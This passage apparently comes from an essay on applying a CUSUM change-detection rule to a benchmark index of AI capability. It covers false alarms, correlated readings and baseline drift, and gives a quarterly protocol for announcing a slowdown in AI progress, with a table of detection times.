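Actual times vary widely around these averages, and users of SigmaXL, a statistics program, can examine the spread by simulation. Even if false alarms come 85 years apart on average, the chance of one within the first ten years is about 11%. For a short series, *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends simulating many series of the planned length with no change, noting the highest value of S in each, and setting h so that only an acceptable share of those values exceed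 it.

The rule also assumes that each reading is independent of the last. If good quarters tend to follow good ones and bad quarters bad ones, false alarms become much more common. In one case Bourazas gives, a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. This could well affect AI, because Farmer and Lafond saw signs of such a pattern in technology costs. The usual remedy is to model the pattern first and apply the rule to what the model doesn't explain.

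The expected gain may also be wrong. An estimate from two years of quarterly data has a standard error of about 0.35 standard deviations. If the estimate is too high by that much, false alarms come every 12 years on average instead of every 85.

The baseline may also vary over time, for example when a laboratory shelves a finished model. In some simulations reported in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, treating a varying baseline as constant caused a false alarm about every 270 observations, although the researchers had set the rule for one every 400. They warn that frequent false alarms may lead people to stop trusting the rule.

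### A protocol for each quarter

A researcher could combine these checks as follows, using the ECI as the main series.

1. Before the first quarter, write down the expected gain (3.5 points a quarter), its standard deviation (2 points), the reference class, and the values k = 0.5 and h = 4. Set a warning level for S at 2.85.
2. On the first day of each quarter, record a forecast of the best score at the end of the quarter and a year later, with ranges.
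3. On the last day, score the forecasts that have come due, calculate x from the rise in the best score, and update S. A quarter without a new record counts as a gain of zero.
4. Run the newest models and two old ones on the frozen tasks, with blind grading.
5. If S passes 2.85, look at a series from outside programming and mathematics, show the unlabelled charts to an outsider, and find out whether any laboratory has held back a finished model.
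6. If S passes 4, announce a slowdown in visible gains, with its estimated date and size, unless the index has changed its method or the old models' scores have moved. Then restart S at zero.

Someone who suspects that a slowdown has already begun can start S at 2, half of h. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that when h is 5, a head start of half of h cuts the average wait to detect a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

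The table gives the average waits if S starts at zero and each deviation is independent of the others and lasts. The standard deviation of 2 points a quarter corresponds to lasting shocks with a standard deviation of 4 points a year.

| New pace (old pace 14 points a year) | Warning | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 months | 11 months |
| 7 | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 9.3 | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 11.2 | 6.3 years | 12 years |
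| 14 (no slowdown) | 25 years | 85 years |

The protocol could catch a complete halt within about a year and a halving of the pace within two or three. It could catch a fall of a third only if the slower pace lasted about five years. A fall of a fifth would usually go unnoticed for a decade, and by then the pace may well have changed again. These times are counted from when a slowdown reaches public releases, so any lag between research and release adds to them.

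A gradual slowdown would take longer to detect than an abrupt one. If the pace fell each year by a tenth of its original value and there were no noise, S would stay at zero for almost three years and pass 4 only after a little over six years. By then the field would have lost about 60% of its pace. Noise would usually trigger the alarm somewhat sooner.
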